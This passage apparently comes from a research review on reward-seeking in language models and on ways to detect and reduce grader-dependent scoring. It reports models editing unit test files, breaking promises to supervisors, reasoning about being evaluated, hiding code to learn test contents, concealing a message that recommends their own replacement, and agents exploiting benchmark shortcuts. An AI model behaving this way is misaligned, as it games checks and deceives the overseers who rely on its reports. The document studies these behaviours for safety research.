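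The method did less well on three other sets of tasks, where the user-pleasing version still sided slightly with the grader. The original model had leaned toward the grader, and fine-tuning moved it toward users on all four sets. The method therefore detected the change, but on three of the four sets it didn't identify users as the authority the model was supposed to favor.

The main test used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from the part of o3's training meant to improve its capabilities. The researchers made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint and ran them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favor grew between the first checkpoint and the last. The estimated probability of an increase rounded to 1.000 against each of the three other authorities. The gaps between those three changed comparatively little.

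The increase was clear on the short Python tasks, but on a set of 133 practice exercises the probability of an increase was only 0.60 to 0.81, depending on the opposing authority. On coding tasks that included a moral dilemma, the gap between grader and users probably shrank. The result comes from one training run of one model.

The researchers then tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. Both had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the unit test files. The table gives the average gap in the grader's favor for comprehensions, in percentage points.

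| Model | Original version | Reward-hacking version |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

If the model had learned only to edit test files, the way it builds lists should not have changed. The invented documents also didn't mention the exploits. The larger gap suggests that training on one kind of hack made gpt-oss-120b more responsive to its grader in general.

The effect in Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was much smaller. Redwood Research already had the impression that this model was less prone to reward hacking. The documents may also have suited it less well because they described OpenAI's grader and leadership.

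### When honesty depends on the grader

Code style matters little in itself, so the researchers ran a similar test on honesty. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and another learned the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor never to use an editing tool that it needed to complete its task.

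| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke promises at a high rate before it learned anything from the documents, and the belief that the grader rewarded completion left that rate almost unchanged, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty nearly eliminated the behavior, even though the copy with this belief had also learned that the leadership wanted the task finished.

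The early checkpoint broke fewer promises after either kind of fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that so many documents about honesty made honesty more prominent in general. A second test, in which the model faces penalties unless it falsifies regulatory reports, also showed a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

If a developer had tested only the copy that thought the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint would have seemed more honest than the early one, because it broke 9% of its promises instead of 24%.

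### Other explanations

Later checkpoints might simply be better at using the documents. The late o3 checkpoint mentioned the documents' claims more often in its reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* therefore repeats the analysis using only responses that correctly recalled an authority's preference, and the gap still grew against all three authorities, with a probability of at least 0.997. But on ten of the 14 sets of tasks, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses, so the comparison uses a small and unusual sample.

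The researchers had better evidence against two other explanations, differences in reasoning length and the choice of scale. The late checkpoint still had the larger gap when they compared responses with reasoning of similar length, and the trend was the same in percentage points as in log-odds.

They also checked whether o3 had come to find claims about graders more believable than claims about users or leadership. When they asked checkpoints to rate the documents' realism on a 20-point scale, the late checkpoint's ratings were 0.2 to 0.9 points lower, with similar drops for every authority. They consider this weak evidence, since a model's stated rating may not reflect how deeply it absorbed a claim.

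A harder problem is that the models rarely mentioned the other authority. On the four original sets of tasks, when the o3 checkpoints reasoned about the documents, they reasoned almost entirely about the grader. The contrastive design rules out a change in the model's beliefs about what users want only if the model considers users' actual preference while it works. If it recalls only that graders like comprehensions, it may still infer that users like them too.

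The researchers partly addressed this by asking the models directly, and every checkpoint recalled the other authority's preference at a high rate. Models also tended to recall best the authority they were trained to please. For instance, the leadership-pleasing version of gpt-oss-120b correctly stated EU law's preference every time after training on the EU documents alone, but only 27% of the time after learning that the leadership preferred the opposite. Failing to mention users could therefore be a sign of reward-seeking. It could also be that the grader comes to mind more easily in coding tasks, because graders have more to do with code than company leaders do. To check this, the researchers suggest setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but they hadn't yet done so.

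The promise-breaking test is less open to this objection, because it's hard to see why a model would infer from a grader's preferences that its developers want it to deceive a supervisor. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the grader would run unit tests and fail it for not finishing, then made the promise and broke it. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the model reasons this way.

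### When the prompt states the preferences

A simpler version of the experiment, which put the conflicting preferences in the prompt and used no invented documents, gave a different result. Both the early and late checkpoints favored the grader, but the late one didn't consistently favor it more. When the conflict was in the user's message, the gap between grader and users rose from 56 to 69 points over training, while the gap between grader and leadership barely changed, from 50 to 48. When the conflict was elsewhere in the prompt, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps.

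The researchers think the late checkpoint more often suspected a test and reasoned about what the testers wanted. It was also worse at following instructions of any kind, which would shrink its gaps. Both explanations are plausible, but part of the case for trusting the documents over the prompts is that the documents gave the expected result. The prompt method had also passed a validation test by correctly identifying which authority the researchers had told a model to please. The evidence that o3 tracked its grader is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did so more as training went on.

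Some critics accept that models can adapt to a grader but think that most of the annoying behavior in everyday use is leftover habit. A model may keep exaggerating its success even after a user says this is unwelcome, which is unlikely to please anyone. The experiment doesn't contradict this view. The paper treats reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, so a model could track its grader on tasks that resemble its training and rely on habit elsewhere.

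### Metagaming

A chain of thought can show what a model considers, though it can't prove what caused the answer. In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of metagaming, its term for reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario in the prompt. In one test, a model deciding whether to falsify a log speculated that another language model might score its reply for believability.

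Metagaming became more common during o3's capabilities training, in tests of both alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and engineering skill. Explicit remarks about being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% of responses on the alignment tests and stayed at zero on the engineering tests. In the log-falsification test, metagaming increased while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend.

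The reasoning also depended on incentives. In one test, the researchers told the model that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored too high, and the model reasoned more about being in an evaluation as training went on. When they changed the threat so that a low score would block deployment, they found no such increase.

OpenAI found very little successful reward hacking in o3's training over the same period. If that is right, the model learned to think about graders though it was rarely rewarded for cheating. This fits the argument that working out what a grader rewards helps on many kinds of task, including those where the grader rewards exactly what the developers want.

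Metagaming isn't the same as reward-seeking, since a model might think about its grader and then ignore it. Critics also find the concept vague, because any good reader considers who wrote a request and why, and may suspect a test when the scenario is contrived. OpenAI agrees that metagaming isn't harmful in itself. But some of OpenAI's examples are hard to explain as ordinary interpretation. In one, the model was told not to use code for its calculations, considered using it anyway, and decided against it because someone might see.

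### Signs of grader awareness inside models

Researchers can also look for response processes that a model doesn't put into words. Højmark and colleagues cite two 2026 system cards, Anthropic's reports on the abilities and risks of its new models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that these signs appeared even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

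In Claude Fable 5, internal activity differed between training environments that were easy to exploit and those that weren't, and this difference grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the activity that represented the grader, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was affecting what the model did. The effects were mostly superficial, such as fewer habits of style and presentation that graders encouraged, and Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misaligned behavior.

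These findings support the o3 results with a different method and a different company's models. But they are mainly about awareness of being graded, and a model may detect that it is being graded without tailoring its answers to the grader.

### Specification gaming in released models

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) is the widest comparison of released models, mostly from 2025. The researchers built eight settings, five of which didn't involve coding, where models could game the specification, which is much the same as reward hacking. Every leading model they tested did so at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the Claude models least.

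Two of the settings come close to testing whether a model tracks its grader, because they compare its behavior under different incentives. In one, a customer service assistant is told to end every conversation with a link for rating its performance. The researchers measured how much more often it left out the link for rude customers than for friendly ones. In the other, an email assistant decides whether its user should read a colleague's message, which recommends replacing either the email assistant or a Slack assistant. The researchers checked whether it hid the message more often when it was the one to be replaced. Hiding the message could be an attempt to avoid replacement as well as to get a better rating.

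The other settings mainly show that a model will exploit a flaw, which it could do out of habit. In one coding setting, for example, one unit test expects a wrong answer, so a model can pass every test only by gaming the specification.

To test whether reinforcement learning causes this behavior, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models from before and after training to reason. Gaming rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. On average, it rose by 43% in the non-coding settings and 301% in the coding settings. The training had included mathematics and coding problems, so the models may have learned habits specific to code as well as a more general tendency to game. Some of the increase reflects greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to exploit it.

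Telling a model not to use a specific exploit reduced gaming in every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which rarely gamed even without the instruction. In a setting where the model could reach a sales quota by logging invalid sales, gaming fell almost to zero. Some models may have misunderstood what the user wanted until the instruction made it clear. But a model that seeks reward might also have obeyed because it took the instruction as a sign of what the grader would check. The results are consistent with both explanations.

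### What happens after safety training?

The o3 checkpoints in the July study had no safety training. Such training might remove a tendency to track the grader or only make it less visible. OpenAI compared metagaming in the last of these checkpoints with that in the released o3.

| Test | Before safety training | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| High scores block deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |
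| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% |

Misaligned actions in the log test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest for its own sake or had learned what graders want in such tests and stopped writing about it. In the test where high scores block deployment, misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. These figures include only metagaming that the models put into words. Anthropic reports that internal signs of grader awareness in Fable 5 were weaker in deployment than in the relevant training environments.

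Newer models still sometimes target the grader directly when under pressure to score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* cites a June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organization that tests AI models. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would face. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

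The July study's results for released models are few and inconsistent. In the choice between comprehensions and loops, the original gpt-oss-120b clearly favored the grader and the original Kimi K2.5 barely did. The researchers tested GPT-5.5, which has had safety training, only by stating the preferences in the prompt. When the conflict appeared in the user's message, GPT-5.5 favored the grader over the two other authorities by 19 and 40 points. Adding one short line that looked like a label from a test changed these gaps to −9 and −5, which means the model then favored the other authorities over the grader.

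The study didn't use the invented documents on GPT-5.5 or the released o3. Using them on the released o3 would show whether safety training had reduced the 78-point gap in the promise-breaking test.

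## How can grader-dependent score be detected and reduced?

Testing a grader usually takes less work than changing what a model believes about it, which requires thousands of invented documents and a fine-tuned copy of the model for each belief. Developers can compare the grader's scores with those of other graders, or edit responses and check whether the scores change when they should. Comparing graders misses any fault they all share, and editing responses finds only the faults that someone thinks to test. Some remedies also seem to overcorrect, making a grader penalize a cue that it used to reward.

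### Several qualities, several graders

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. The methods might be ratings by parents and by peers, as in Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix*. Suppose both groups rate children's shyness and anxiety. There is convergent evidence if the parents' ratings of shyness correlate with the peers' ratings of shyness, and discriminant evidence if the parents' ratings of shyness correlate much less with their own ratings of anxiety. If the parents' ratings of the two traits correlate strongly, they may reflect only a general impression of each child.

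The same design works for a reward. Suppose two language-model judges each rate programs for correctness and for the clarity of their documentation. Each set of scores has a variance of 1, of which 0.5 comes from the quality being rated, 0.3 from irrelevant features that raise the judge's scores, and 0.2 from random error. Correctness and clarity have a covariance of 0.1. In the first column of the table, different irrelevant features raise each judge's scores. In the second column, half of each judge's irrelevant variance comes from a feature that raises both judges' scores, such as a confident tone.

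| Correlation between scores for | Separate biases | Half the bias shared |
|---|---|---|
| Same quality, same judge, repeated | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Same quality, different judges | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Different qualities, same judge | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Different qualities, different judges | 0.10 | 0.25 |

In the first column, correctness and clarity correlate at 0.40 when one judge rates both, but only at 0.10 when different judges do. The design exactly measures the judge's irrelevant variance, which is the difference of 0.30. In the second column, the judges agree more about each quality but measure it no better. Their shared preference for confidence is also mistaken for a real link between correctness and clarity, so the design finds only half of the irrelevant variance. Unit tests and a human reader would therefore be a better choice of methods than two language models, because they are less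 likely to make the same mistakes.

The example also suggests a problem with adding up one judge's scores on several criteria, as many rubrics do. When judges have separate biases, irrelevant features account for 30% of the variance in one judge's correctness score, but 43% of the variance in the sum of that judge's correctness and clarity scores, because the same preference raises both. If one judge rates correctness and another rates clarity, the share falls to 27%.

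### Splitting the variance

Generalizability theory divides the variance in scores among its sources, such as responses, raters and tasks. *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a methods tutorial, applies it to language models that rate requests written by learners of English. All its data are simulated, so the figures aren't estimates for real models. In the simulation, three models rate 120 requests using four wordings of the same instructions, with five runs of each combination.

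| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between responses | 67.5% |
| Some models or prompts are harsher overall | 8.6% |
| Models rank the responses differently | 9.5% |
| Prompts rank the responses differently | 3.2% |
| Rankings depend on the combination of model and prompt | 4.5% |
| Differences between runs, and other error | 6.7% |

Researchers often check a judge by running it several times with the same prompt. Here that gives an agreement of 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect, but it detects only the error in the last row. The generalizability coefficient counts the three rows above it as error too:

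coefficient = response variance / (response variance + variance of ranking errors)

The coefficient is 0.74 for a single rating. Averaging five runs of one model with one prompt raises it only to 0.78, while averaging four ratings from two models and two prompts raises it to 0.88.

In a reward signal, the third row is grader-specific error. If it is large, replacing the grader would change which responses training reinforces. Error that all the graders share is in the first row along with real quality, because a response that every grader overrates looks like a better response.

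The tutorial demonstrates this by building a preference for long answers into all three simulated models. The average of their ratings still passes the usual checks. It correlates at 0.88 with the average human rating and has almost the same mean. The bias appears only when the tutorial subtracts the human score from the models' score and regresses the difference on length. On a scale of 0 to 5, the models give an extra 0.23 points (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.32) for each standard deviation of length, about 9.5 words.

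The length bias makes the models look more reliable. Their response variance is 1.089, compared with 0.871 for the human raters, and the tutorial attributes part of the difference to length. If the models had the human raters' response variance and the same error variance as now, the coefficient for a single rating would be 0.69 instead of 0.74.

A length check detects only a preference for length. Afrin and Shihab's correction doesn't require developers to guess which feature is causing the problem, but it needs two outside measures with unrelated errors.

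### What reliability statistics describe

Item response theory, which testers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions, can also separate a response's quality from a judge's scoring habits. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used a version for ratings on a scale:

probability of a score of at least k = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (quality − threshold for k)))

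The value *a* measures how sharply the judge distinguishes better responses from worse ones, and the thresholds measure how much quality it requires for each score. Choi and colleagues gave each judge an original prompt and three slightly altered versions, with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. They estimated *a* and the thresholds separately for each version, but estimated a single quality for each response across all versions.

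None of the seven judges met the study's standards for consistency and reliability on every criterion. Choi and colleagues then compared the judges' quality estimates with those from human ratings. For summary coherence, every judge's estimates rose with the human scores, but at different rates. They call this a calibration mismatch, in which judges and people measure the same thing on different scales. For one measure of image quality, some judges' estimates leveled off or fell as human scores rose. This is a validity gap, since the judges may be measuring something else.

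A validity gap makes training reward the wrong thing, whereas a difference in scale does little harm if the judge still ranks responses correctly and training compares responses with one another. On the text tasks, however, individual scores correlated with human scores at only about 0.2 to 0.5, so a difference in scale is unlikely to be the whole problem there. The quality estimates also come from the judge's own scores, so if a judge overrates confident answers under all four versions of the prompt, the model will count confidence as quality.

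Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, criticizes one of Choi and colleagues' standards, which treats a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge. Reliability also depends on how much the responses differ, so even an excellent judge will have low reliability if the responses are all about equally good. Choi and colleagues' results seem to include a case of this. All seven judges had a reliability between 0.34 and 0.53 on whether a chatbot's reply was understandable, which suggests that the replies or the yes-or-no scale were at least partly responsible for the low reliability.

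Zhu demonstrated the problem with 180 short science answers, each of which Claude Haiku 4.5 had checked against a list of ten claims. KR-20, a classical statistic for how consistently yes-or-no items rank people, was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. Anyone who used KR-20 to measure the judge's reliability would have given almost the same rating to a perfect judge. In simulations with the judge's actual error rate of 4.72%, changing only how much the answers varied moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

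Comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones was more informative, showing that the judge accepted 10.4% of the claims missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those present. A model trained on these verdicts could sometimes get credit for writing something close to a required claim.

### Testing a judge in both directions

Rescoring altered essays shows whether a scorer responds to changes it should ignore. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* adds the opposite test, whether a judge responds to changes it shouldn't ignore. It calls the two results invariance and sensitivity:

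invariance = share of construct-preserving edits that leave the verdict the same

sensitivity = share of construct-changing edits that change the verdict

Developers need to measure both invariance and sensitivity. A judge that gives every response the same verdict has an invariance of 1 but a sensitivity of 0, while a judge that changes its verdict after any edit has an invariance of 0 and a sensitivity of 1.

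The construct in this study was whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits widened what the claim covered, such as by changing "some" to "all", and others made it more certain, such as by deleting "may". The control edits changed only the formatting, the level of formality or the order of clauses. One language model wrote the edits and another checked them. Three people then compared the two versions of each claim, without knowing which was the original, and decided whether the second claimed more than the evidence supported. The study kept an edit only if a majority confirmed its intended effect.

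Seven judges from other model families graded the claims, and the researchers set a cutoff for each judge that kept its invariance at 0.90 or higher. Invariance averaged 0.945 and sensitivity averaged 0.319.

| Edit | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| *Should change the verdict* | |
| Stronger quantifier | 44.5% |
| Extension to another domain | 44.5% |
| Condition removed | 37.9% |
| One observation restated as a general fact | 35.8% |
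| Wider population | 29.9% |
| Intensifier added | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed | 21.0% |
| *Should not change the verdict* | |
| Clauses reordered | 8.4% |
| Formality changed | 5.3% |
| Formatting changed | 2.9% |

All seven judges were better at noticing when an edit broadened a claim than when it made the claim more certain. Sensitivity averaged 0.383 for broadened claims and 0.262 for more certain ones. It also varied between judges, from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

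The two conditions correspond roughly to Messick's two threats. A judge that fails on invariance gives or deducts points for something irrelevant, while one that fails on sensitivity leaves part of the construct unmeasured, even if its instructions mention that part. If a judge rarely detects a missing hedge, a model can delete hedges and lose few points. If the judge also gives higher scores for a confident tone, deleting hedges raises the model's score.

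The low sensitivity is partly due to the method. A looser cutoff would make verdicts change more often after both kinds of edit, and a judge may detect that a claim is stronger but still give the same verdict. Most of the judges were also small, inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better. But the sensitivity of 0.319 was well above the 0.055 rate at which control edits changed verdicts, so the judges did respond to the construct, though not often.

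More seriously, the invariance figure doesn't cover length. The study originally had two edits meant to lengthen a claim without changing it, but the three annotators disagreed too often about whether the longer version claimed more. One of them usually thought that describing something more precisely changed the claim, and the other two almost never did. The researchers dropped both edits, so the high invariance doesn't show that the judges had no length bias.

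### Labels that surface features can predict

Developers often validate a judge by its agreement with a public set of labels. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* tested how well a simple program could predict such labels from only surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting. Given two responses, the program identified the preferred one 55% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice.

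| Label set | Labels predicted from surface features |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench, human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

A judge could therefore agree with 67% of the MT-Bench votes without using the content of the answers. The researchers recommend publishing the surface program's score next to the judge's. The result doesn't show that two-thirds of the votes were about style, because a longer answer can also be a better one. The researchers could test a program fitted to one set on another in two comparisons, and the surface patterns carried over only weakly. Many of the clues are therefore probably peculiar to one set, like a teacher's habit of making the correct option the longest.

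### Rewriting flawed items

The most direct remedy is to rewrite the checklist lines that cause the most errors. In Zhu's study, five of the 130 lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so rewriting 4% of the lines could remove up to 29% of the errors. Identifying these lines requires correct labels, and rewriting them wouldn't help with errors that occur across all lines, such as those of a judge that always overrates confidence.

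Rewriting can also reverse a clue instead of removing it. The designers of RewardBench tried to prevent length bias by limiting the length of the preferred responses. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* found that the preferred response was the longer one in only 40.3% of pairs, so a program that always chose the shorter response would be right 59.7% of the time. A reward model biased toward short responses would get undeserved credit on this benchmark.

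RM-Bench does better at removing style as a clue to the label. It includes both answers in each pair at three levels of style, so a polished answer is as likely to be wrong as a plain one. Surface features then predict only 54.7% of the labels.

Instructing whoever writes the items may not be enough. In the same study, researchers asked a language model to lengthen claims without changing them. Even after three revisions of the prompt, it kept adding phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. The share of edits that most annotators thought had changed the claim fell from 67.4% to 10.9% when a program rejected phrases on a fixed list.

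### Debiasing judges

Another remedy is to train the judge to ignore irrelevant cues. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested judges for 12 biases, including preferences for length, citations, attractive formatting and assertive wording. They measured how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong after they added a cue. They then trained judges on preference data to which they had added bad answers containing the cues.

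For a judge based on Qwen2.5-7B, the share of correct verdicts that the cues overturned fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The table gives the results for a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B.

| | Ordinary training | Training with cues |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on original pairs | 79.8% | 77.2% |
| Correct on pairs with cues | 60.0% | 83.7% |
| Correct verdicts overturned by cues | 31.2% | 9.3% |

In the second column, the reward model was 6.5 percentage points more accurate with the cues than without them, although a model that ignored the cues should be about equally accurate in both cases. It may have learned to penalize the cues, because the added answers that contained them in training were always bad. In seven of the nine bias tests that apply to reward models, the cue was again in the worse answer, so a model that marked down citations and assertive wording would do well.

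Zhou and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and rewriting the pairs to add the cues may instead have made the worse answers slightly worse. Putting each cue in the better answer half the time, as RM-Bench does with style, would help distinguish the two explanations. If the reward model did learn a penalty, its scores still contain irrelevant variance, but in the opposite direction. A policy trained on those scores could learn to leave out citations even when a reader needs them. Lukassen and colleagues found something similar in newer judges, which had gone from tolerating padding to penalizing the better answer for it.

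The training had little effect on general accuracy. The Llama reward model improved slightly on three of four other benchmarks and fell from 60.6% to 56.6% on the fourth.

### Editing a reward model

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, changed reward models without retraining them. Many reward models represent a response as a long list of numbers, multiply each number by a weight and add up the results to get the reward. HARVE looks for pairs of responses in which the reward model prefers a flawed answer to a good one. For each kind of flaw, it calculates the average difference between the two lists, which gives a direction that the model wrongly rewards. It then subtracts the part of the weights that lies along those directions:

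new weights = old weights − α × part of the old weights along the flawed directions

On a new benchmark of 1,203 pairs, eight reward models preferred the good answer more often after the edit, with an average gain of more than 20 percentage points for the flaws it targeted. The edit did better than fine-tuning on the same examples for all eight models.

It is possible to work out from the formula whether the edit removes the unwanted reward or reverses it:

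new reward for moving in a flawed direction = (1 − α) × old reward

If α is 1, moving in that direction no longer affects the reward. Liu and colleagues chose a separate α for each of eight models by trying different values, and their choices ranged from 1.10 to 2.50. At 2.50, a bonus of one point becomes a penalty of 1.5 points.

Many of the flawed answers deserve a lower score, for example because they leave out a caveat that a lawyer would include. But the directions also overlap with a general direction for style, with an average cosine similarity of 0.40 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated), so the edit probably also penalizes some polished writing.

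The side effects were mixed. In Liu and colleagues' detailed results, performance on the flaws they hadn't targeted fell for three of the eight models, by up to 1.9 points, although they write that it improved for all eight. On the hard part of RM-Bench, a reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B improved from 32% to 64% on chat and from 26% to 47% on code, but fell from 36% to 29% on mathematics.

Liu and colleagues haven't yet trained a policy with the edited reward models. That is the most important test, because training can lead a policy to exploit flaws that the benchmark doesn't cover, including flaws in the new penalties.

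### Telling agents to respect validity

The last remedy is to ask the model not to exploit the grader, without changing the grader itself. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on three kinds of machine-learning task, each with a shortcut that raised the score on a public test but not on a hidden one. In one task, each row of data belonged to an entity, such as a user, and the same entities appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up an entity's past results instead of learning a general pattern. The hidden test contained only new entities, so it worked much like an audit test for score inflation.

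Half the runs included a rule against relying on leaked data, duplicates, overlapping entities or other shortcuts. Language-model judges then decided whether each agent's final solution was a reward hack.

| Agent | Hacked without the rule | Hacked with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
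| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The rule made GPT-5.4 hack much less often but made little difference overall, and DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked more often with it. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it didn't help either. They hacked in 56.3% of runs with this request and 55.6% without it. In an earlier trial on a different task, just asking an agent to log its experiments had seemed to stop the cheating, but that trial had only three runs per condition.

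Some of these hacks are debatable. Looking up a user's past results is sensible if the system will only ever serve the same users, and the agents were instructed to get the best possible public score. That defense is weaker when a rule specifically warns against overlapping entities. Most agents also showed some awareness of what they were doing. Six of the seven named the shortcut or questioned the method in at least 88% of their runs that both judges called hacks.

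An instruction like this doesn't remove irrelevant variance from the score, since using the shortcut still improves a run's public result. If developers trained agents on that result, they would reinforce the runs that broke the rule and could teach the agents to ignore it. Rewarding the hidden score instead would remove the advantage of looking up entities. But the hidden test would have to keep changing, because an agent can raise its score on a fixed set of labels by trying enough solutions, even in another BAITBENCH task where the labels are random coin flips.
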